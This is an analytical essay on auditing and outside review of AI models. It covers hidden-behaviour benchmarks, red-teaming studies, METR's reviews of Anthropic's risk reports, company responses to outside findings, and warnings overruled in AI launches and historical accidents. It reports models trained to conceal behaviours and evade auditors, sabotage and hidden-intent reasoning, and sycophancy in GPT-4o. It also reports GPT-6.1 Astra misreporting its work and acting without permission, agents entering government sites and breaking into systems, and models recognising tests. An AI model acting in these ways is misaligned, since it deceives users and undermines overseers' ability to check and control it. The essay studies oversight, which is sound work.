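*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built to test searches for hidden behaviour. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear or being loyal to a particular country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent with a choice of tools searched for these behaviours. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of messages to the model under test.

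The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learnt it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learnt it from demonstrations, and training the models further to avoid detection made them even harder to audit. An auditor's recall on planted flaws may therefore poorly predict its recall on flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

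What an auditor can find also depends on their access to the model. An auditor who can only chat with it has to find a message that triggers a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for auditors who are allowed to retrain a small part of the model. In controlled tests, retraining on a small, fixed set of examples exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know the trigger. Nobody has yet properly compared this method with other ways of auditing, but the results are a good reason for companies to give outside auditors more than chat access.

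### Models as attackers

Companies also use AI models to attack other models. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024), based on Microsoft's testing, concludes that automation can cover more risks but that people remain crucial. For example, people still tell the attacking model what to look for.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions given to red-teamers matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions. The versions named different harms and described them broadly, more narrowly, or with one specific example. A single attacking model then used each version to write 100 attacks on each of five target models, 22,500 in all. Another model judged which attacks had worked.

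Overall, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with narrower ones and 17.3% with the most specific. But the effect varied by type of harm. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and for threats to people's autonomy, and raised it for psychological harm. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These last two comparisons are less reliable because each of the five original texts either had the feature or lacked it, so another difference between the texts could explain the result.

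The choice of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model did. A company that reports few successful attacks may therefore have a safe model, or its instructions may have led the attacker to look in the wrong places. The success rate also does not measure how many distinct flaws the attacks expose, so an attacker that exploits one weakness a thousand times would score better than one that finds ten different weaknesses but often fails.

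### Red-teaming for show

Feffer and colleagues warned in a 2024 review that red-teaming was close to becoming "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON and others at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All six found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published examples of what the testers had found. The companies often gave too little detail about repairs for outsiders to tell whether the problems had been fixed.

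Feffer and colleagues partly blame the testers' position. Employees have an interest in the product's release and may never recommend stopping it. An outside team, like an outside reviewer of a company's written risk report, is freer to recommend stopping the release but usually can't enforce it. Managers can also overrule either group's warnings.

Six public cases can't show what companies do in private, and releasing a model after fixing its flaws can be reasonable. The review also found that, in every case, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. So the charge applies mainly to companies that cite an exercise as proof of safety without saying what it covered or what they changed. Testing before release hasn't removed every serious flaw. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported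 that the Government Accountability Office had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots, despite initial refusals.

One response is to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that many researchers didn't know which ones existed or applied to them. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The same flaw can affect several companies' models, but recipients rarely passed reports on, so the person who found it had to fill in a different form for each company.

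After consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a flaw-report form that can go to several developers, security centres and public databases at once. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail, so only six fields are required and the first few answers determine which further questions appear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes centres that would send each report to everyone subscribed to that model or type of risk. It also calls for "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith.

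A shared form can also give several organisations a dated record of a warning, which makes the warning harder to ignore quietly but can't force any of them to act.

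## Outside reviews of AI companies and how often their findings are acted on

Some AI companies write long reports arguing that their models pose little risk, and let outsiders check the argument. These reviewers mostly read documents and question staff, whereas red-teamers attack a model directly. The reviewers have to decide whether the evidence, most of which the company holds, supports the company's conclusion.

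METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updates* list five between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | Subject | Non-public material METR used | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted passages, written answers, staff interviews | Low |
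| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Redacted passages, other internal material | Low |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions, written answers | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Models pursuing unintended goals | Internal version of the report only | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Models automating research | Private version of the report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

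METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all five times. It disagreed more often about whether Anthropic had shown the risk to be low, and Anthropic changed what it wrote in response to some of METR's questions.

### An answer that changed when METR asked again

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of *sabotage* was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a back door in a program or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

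METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than two months of exchanges about this argument. Anthropic shared a draft on 20 August, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR then sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. Several were about the model's written reasoning, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out, so the reasoning becomes much weaker evidence of what the model intends.

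Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic to investigate further. Anthropic found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this error alone, because only Anthropic knew how it had trained the model.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review lists 3 and 9. This suggests that Anthropic resolved many of the objections, but the counts don't show what share of METR's objections Anthropic acted on, because some of the published issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

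METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one of these interviews before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

METR (2026) reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March. It published one review of the version Anthropic released on 11 February and another of a revised version METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinion.

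### A missing answer counted as "no"

By early 2026, Claude models were passing most of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that they couldn't do research by themselves, so those tests could no longer show this. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. It concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

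METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines this survey, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", they would have given the same answers as if they had all put it at zero.

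Eleven people chose "unlikely", and five initially gave another answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no" and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR more accurately wrote that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

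The correction only changes the count from 16 to 15. METR still rightly listed the error as a significant issue, because readers who see "none" will assume that everybody gave an answer. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Anyone who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer would have kept it, so the follow-up could only make the result look safer. METR rated this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that anyone had been strongly pressured.

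The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. It opened with an explanation that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can estimate such effects accurately.

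The questionnaire had no options between 0% and 50%, an obvious flaw that a reviewer could notice without knowing how to build a language model. But the reviewer had to see the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately. Finding the miscount also took access to the company's correspondence more than technical skill.

Another of METR's objections did need some understanding of AI research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR replied that AI progress could become dangerously fast before that point, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction. Half a year later, METR was studying that kind of acceleration inside Anthropic.

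METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research independently, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Reviewers won't always have this outside evidence, since a model that a company hasn't released has no record of public use.

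METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and two finished reviews on 27 April. The original review covered the report as it stood. The updated review dropped two objections that METR expected Anthropic to address, although the public report had not yet been corrected. These objections were to the miscount and to the report's omission of "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR also published the original review, which keeps both objections on record, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use that one.

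Editing the report could correct the miscount but not the problems with the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as what the company spends on research.

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. That August, Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in this area. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic took eleven months to notice, so METR might have missed the failure too. But a favourable review of one section doesn't show that the others are sound.

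### Reading the report and seeing the data

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report, with very different levels of access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

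The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal document they read included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

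The November assessment was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's researchers and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and test scores, including those of unreleased models. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

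Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of test scores put it at 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

This access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

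The public statement of "less than two" was literally true, since the figure was 1.97, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right. Making this objection required information that was not in the public report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report, went further, writing that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and notes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial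 acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding.

The public can't check much of the evidence behind these reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

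Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the assessment at all. He wants Congress to demand the full version.

The October reviewers had to trust Anthropic's description of its own evidence, but readers could compare much of their reasoning with a public report. When METR was able to examine the evidence itself in November, readers had to trust METR. Reviewers' independence matters more when they have deeper access, because nobody else can check the result. Giving a second, separate team the same access would help, even if neither team could publish the evidence.

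### Claude as a reviewer of Anthropic's report

A Claude model, as well as METR, reviewed the section on unintended goals in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That section mainly concerns two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, so the Claude model was reviewing an argument about how dangerous Claude models are. Its review takes up about two pages of the report, under the heading "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

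Claude has no salary or shares at stake, and a fresh conversation could free it from the influence of the people who wrote the report. But Anthropic trained Claude, wrote the report and published the review. Claude also likely shares misconceptions with the models under assessment, and possibly hidden goals, if those models have any.

Claude's approval is therefore almost no evidence that Claude can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reviewing model is deceptive, that a deceptive model would always approve the report, and that an honest one would approve it 90% of the time. An approval would then raise the chance that the model is deceptive from 1% to 1.1%.

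An objection from Claude can be much more useful. If Claude points out a missing step or a claim without evidence, a person can check the point without trusting Claude. A company could therefore use Claude as a critic, as long as somebody else is the judge.

### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic had the right to veto most of METR's early reviews but didn't use it. In May, for example, it could have stopped publication altogether, although METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under similar terms and made only minor changes after the company's comments.

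On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement that would give a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

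Limiting a company to redactions is an improvement over giving it a veto, which may keep the public from ever learning the reviewer's conclusion. With redactions, the public learns the conclusion even when the reasons are redacted. But the November assessment shows how much a company can still withhold.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, which was in early talks to join them, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others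 can repeat, as well as access.

Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the review begins. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. It had found them through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

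OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a similar arrangement in September. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first announced the plan for embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check and that the comparison with banking is dangerously misleading.

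Gyges' main objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they review. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also grew out of an organisation supported by Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky used to run. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and was one of the four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, but Gyges notes that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme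 that Coefficient Giving had funded.

Gyges also thinks that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

METR has said that it doesn't claim to have audited any company or to provide meaningful accountability, so Gyges' complaint about the banking comparison applies more to Amodei than to METR's reviews. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one grant of $10 million, though its donors may still have common interests.

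METR's published work is better evidence. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and concluded in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which a reviewer anxious to please the company would be unlikely to do. However, METR has also agreed with every overall judgment that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would do so if the risk was low, but a reviewer influenced by friendship might too, raising many detailed objections without raising the most important one. A better test would be a case where METR thinks a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

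Whether a small staff is a problem depends on the task. METR needed only a few people to find the flaws in a 16-person survey. But in the search for break-ins, Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review. Six people each reading one a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 12 years to read them all. A small team can estimate how common a problem is from a random sample, but the sample would almost certainly miss four incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. To find incidents that rare, the team has to rely on automated searches, such as the one Anthropic ran with Claude.

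Nobody has really answered the objection that outside reviewers lack authority. The new terms protect METR's right to publish its conclusions, but they don't require Anthropic to act on them.

### Significant findings with no public response

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a survey by Stephen Casper and three co-authors released in November 2026, looked for public records of AI companies' responses to outside reports. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

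Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 findings, but many didn't call for a response from any company. They kept only those that gave empirical evidence of a problem involving an identifiable model or developer. The problem also had to be a credible safety hazard by the standards that leading developers publish for themselves. They then applied a stricter test of whether the risk was significant.

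| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a qualifying response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

Companies made no qualifying response to 86% of the significant findings. A response qualified only if the company took a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and say explicitly that the outside finding had led to it.

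Because of the last two requirements, the survey can't show how many problems companies fixed. The 154 findings would include any flaw that a company repaired without saying so, or that it announced repairing without crediting the evaluator, perhaps because its own staff had found the flaw too. Companies could therefore have acted on anywhere from 25 to 179 of the findings. The number of flaws actually removed could be lower than 25, because a qualifying response doesn't prove that the repair worked. Companies also had little time to respond to some of the reports, which evaluators published only in the summer of 2026.

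Rules that count only new safeguards or changes to the model can leave out useful results. In 2025, a question from METR led Anthropic to investigate its training and correct its report, but the correction would probably not have counted under such rules.

A more recent case would come closer to counting under the survey's rules. In October 2026 METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has publicly announced this specific safeguard, but it would count only if OpenAI also credited the exercise, even though the monitoring would be the same either way.

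The requirement for credit still has a purpose. If an evaluator reports a dangerous flaw and the company never mentions it, a hospital or government department that uses the model can't tell whether the flaw is still there, and other evaluators can't test a fix they don't know about. The survey is good evidence that companies rarely say publicly what they did about a finding, but much weaker evidence that they ignored it.

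The Belfer Center survey found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and that only one case involved binding action.

### What other industries require

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing flaws, verifying the fixes and following up. American law offers several models, which differ mainly in how much power they give the reviewer.

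The Food and Drug Administration can put a clinical trial on hold, and the company may not give anyone the experimental drug until the agency is satisfied. Neither METR nor any other evaluator working at an AI company's invitation has comparable power over a new model.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a regulator for accounting firms, gave a firm 12 months to correct weaknesses that inspectors found in its quality controls. The criticism could become public only if the regulator was not satisfied with the correction. A similar rule for AI would let companies fix a dangerous flaw without publicizing it, while an outsider checked the fix.

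The National Transportation Safety Board has less power than either, because it can investigate accidents and recommend changes but can't order anybody to make them. However, the Secretary of Transportation has to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board sends to the Secretary, and give reasons for any refusal. The board then tracks whether the response was acceptable.

This last model would be the easiest to apply to AI evaluators because it allows for mistakes by the reviewer. A company could reject a mistaken finding as long as it explained why. Under such a rule, Casper and colleagues could have sorted their 154 findings into those that companies had fixed, disputed or ignored. Companies could still reply without changing anything, so someone would also have to test the fixes.

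## Cases in which a reviewer's warning was overruled

In four of the five cases below, the people in charge were warned before a launch or take-off and went ahead despite the warning. Such warnings should be easier to act on than many outside evaluations of AI models, because the people in charge can still wait. Outside evaluators often report on models that people are already using.

### The ChatGPT update that felt slightly off

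In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Before the launch, staff who specialise in model behaviour tested the new version by talking to it, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the testers explicitly named it.

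OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch the update without saying who made it. The model had generally done well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company considered holding the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it.

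The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI describes the launch as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed because the A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating used to train it. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learnt to please people will do well on such ratings, so the test was likely to miss the sycophancy that the training had introduced. Although the testers couldn't say what was wrong, they were more independent reviewers than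 the users.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination (stating invented things as fact), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These promises commit the company to weighing a tester's unease, but they don't give testers the power to stop a launch or require anyone to answer their objections.

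### The model that OpenAI shelved

Seventeen months later, OpenAI's researchers tested a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and found it worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

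This warning was a set of poor results on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. The news reports don't identify who decided to hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company had been aiming for an October launch and would now work on the safety of later models.

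OpenAI may have learnt from 2025, but the circumstances were also very different. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. NPR also reports that AI executives were due to meet the US president the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been unusually hard to defend that week.

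OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's safety report, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

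*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early users also complained about unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the model ended too soon, despite its impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI replied that some of these users had missed last-minute improvements. As with GPT-4o, testers' impressions conflicted with the scores, but it's too early to say that the testers were right this time.

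In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Holding back the release keeps the flaw from the public but doesn't repair it, and Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave its cause in place.

### Challenger, 1986

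On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the space shuttle Challenger's launch site in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between each booster's sections. Cold rubber is stiff, so the rings might not seal the joints quickly enough to hold back hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), more soot had blown past the seals than on any other launch.

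Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. They chose that limit because it was the lowest temperature they had experience with, and they couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals best, later told the presidential commission on the accident, "I had no data to quantify it." NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F. One said that he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

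Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers withdrew the objection without asking the engineers to vote. They said that the data were inconclusive and that a second ring would probably hold if the first failed. The NASA officials with the final say never learnt of the objection.

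Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly testified that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe.

The engineers actually had better evidence than they presented. During the call, the discussion of temperature centred on flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. The commission added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest is

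7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This calculation can't show that the seals would fail near freezing, which was far outside anyone's experience. But it would have answered the managers' point about the warm launch, and it took only arithmetic and a complete list of flights.

### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport forced many aircraft to land on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Late that afternoon, two Boeing 747s were on the Tenerife runway in thick fog. A KLM aircraft stood at one end, ready to leave, while a Pan Am aircraft taxied towards it along the same runway. The crews couldn't see each other, and the controller couldn't see either aircraft.

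The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. Moments later, his flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew tell the controller that they would report when they were clear of the runway. The engineer asked the two pilots whether the Pan Am aircraft wasn't clear yet. The captain hadn't caught the question, so the engineer repeated it. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes" and kept accelerating. About 15 seconds later, the two aircraft collided. The accident killed 583 people and remains the deadliest in aviation history.

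The captain apparently believed that he had clearance. The controller had just given him the route to fly after take-off, using the word "take-off", and two simultaneous radio messages had partly drowned out the instruction to wait. He was also short of time, because Dutch law strictly limited crews' working hours and a longer delay could have stranded everyone on the island overnight.

Spanish investigators listed the captain's reply to the flight engineer among the basic causes of the accident, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding over the radio. Both explanations can be true, since the flight engineer's question was the last chance to discover the misunderstanding. Less than a minute earlier, the first officer had stopped the captain from starting too soon by saying that they didn't have clearance yet. This was a plain statement that the captain could check,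 and he told the first officer to ask for clearance. The flight engineer's later warning was a question, which the captain could answer from his own mistaken belief.

### Elaine Bromiley, 2005

Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went to a private clinic in England on 29 March 2005 for a routine sinus operation. After putting her to sleep, the anaesthetist couldn't keep her airway open or get a breathing tube into her windpipe. Her blood oxygen level fell to about 40%, when it should be above 95%. A second anaesthetist and the surgeon came to help. Under emergency guidelines, doctors who can neither insert a tube nor get air into the lungs any other way should cut an opening in the front of the neck.

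Several nurses recognised how serious this was. One fetched the equipment for opening the neck and told the doctors it was ready. Another arranged a bed in intensive care but cancelled it when the doctors seemed to think she was overreacting. According to Elaine's husband Martin, an airline pilot, two of the nurses knew what needed to happen but didn't know how to broach the subject.

The decision belonged to three experienced doctors, and none of them had clearly taken charge. They kept trying to insert a tube, and they seem to have lost track of time because they were concentrating on it. Her oxygen level stayed dangerously low for about 20 minutes. They eventually stopped and waited for her to wake up, but she never did, and she died 13 days later.

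Michael Harmer, a professor of anaesthetics, reviewed her care at her husband's request and described much of this sequence. "Overruled" may be too strong for what happened to the nurses. Telling a surgeon that equipment is ready leaves him to work out that he should use it, and the three people working on the patient may not have recognised the remark as a warning.

### What the cases share

Six conditions could plausibly explain why these warnings failed, but few of them hold in every case.

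| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Astra | Challenger | Tenerife | Bromiley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer couldn't stop the work | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vague warning against a firm number | Yes | No | Partly | Vague, but no number | No, the number supported the nurses |
| Objector had to prove the danger | Yes | No | Yes | In effect | In effect |
| Reviewer ranked lower | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
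| Deadline favoured going ahead | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody had to give a reasoned reply | Apparently | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Launched, then withdrawn | Shelved | Launched | Took off | Kept trying |

Numerical evidence explains less about which warnings are heeded than the GPT-4o case alone would suggest. OpenAI trusted its scores over its testers' impressions, and GPT-6.1's poor scores probably made that model easier to hold back. But in the operating theatre, the oxygen reading supported the nurses and was displayed on a monitor for everyone to see, and the doctors still carried on with the tube.

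Deadlines don't explain every case either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 even though it had planned to launch it in October, and in Elaine Bromiley's case the shortage of time was a reason to listen to the nurses.

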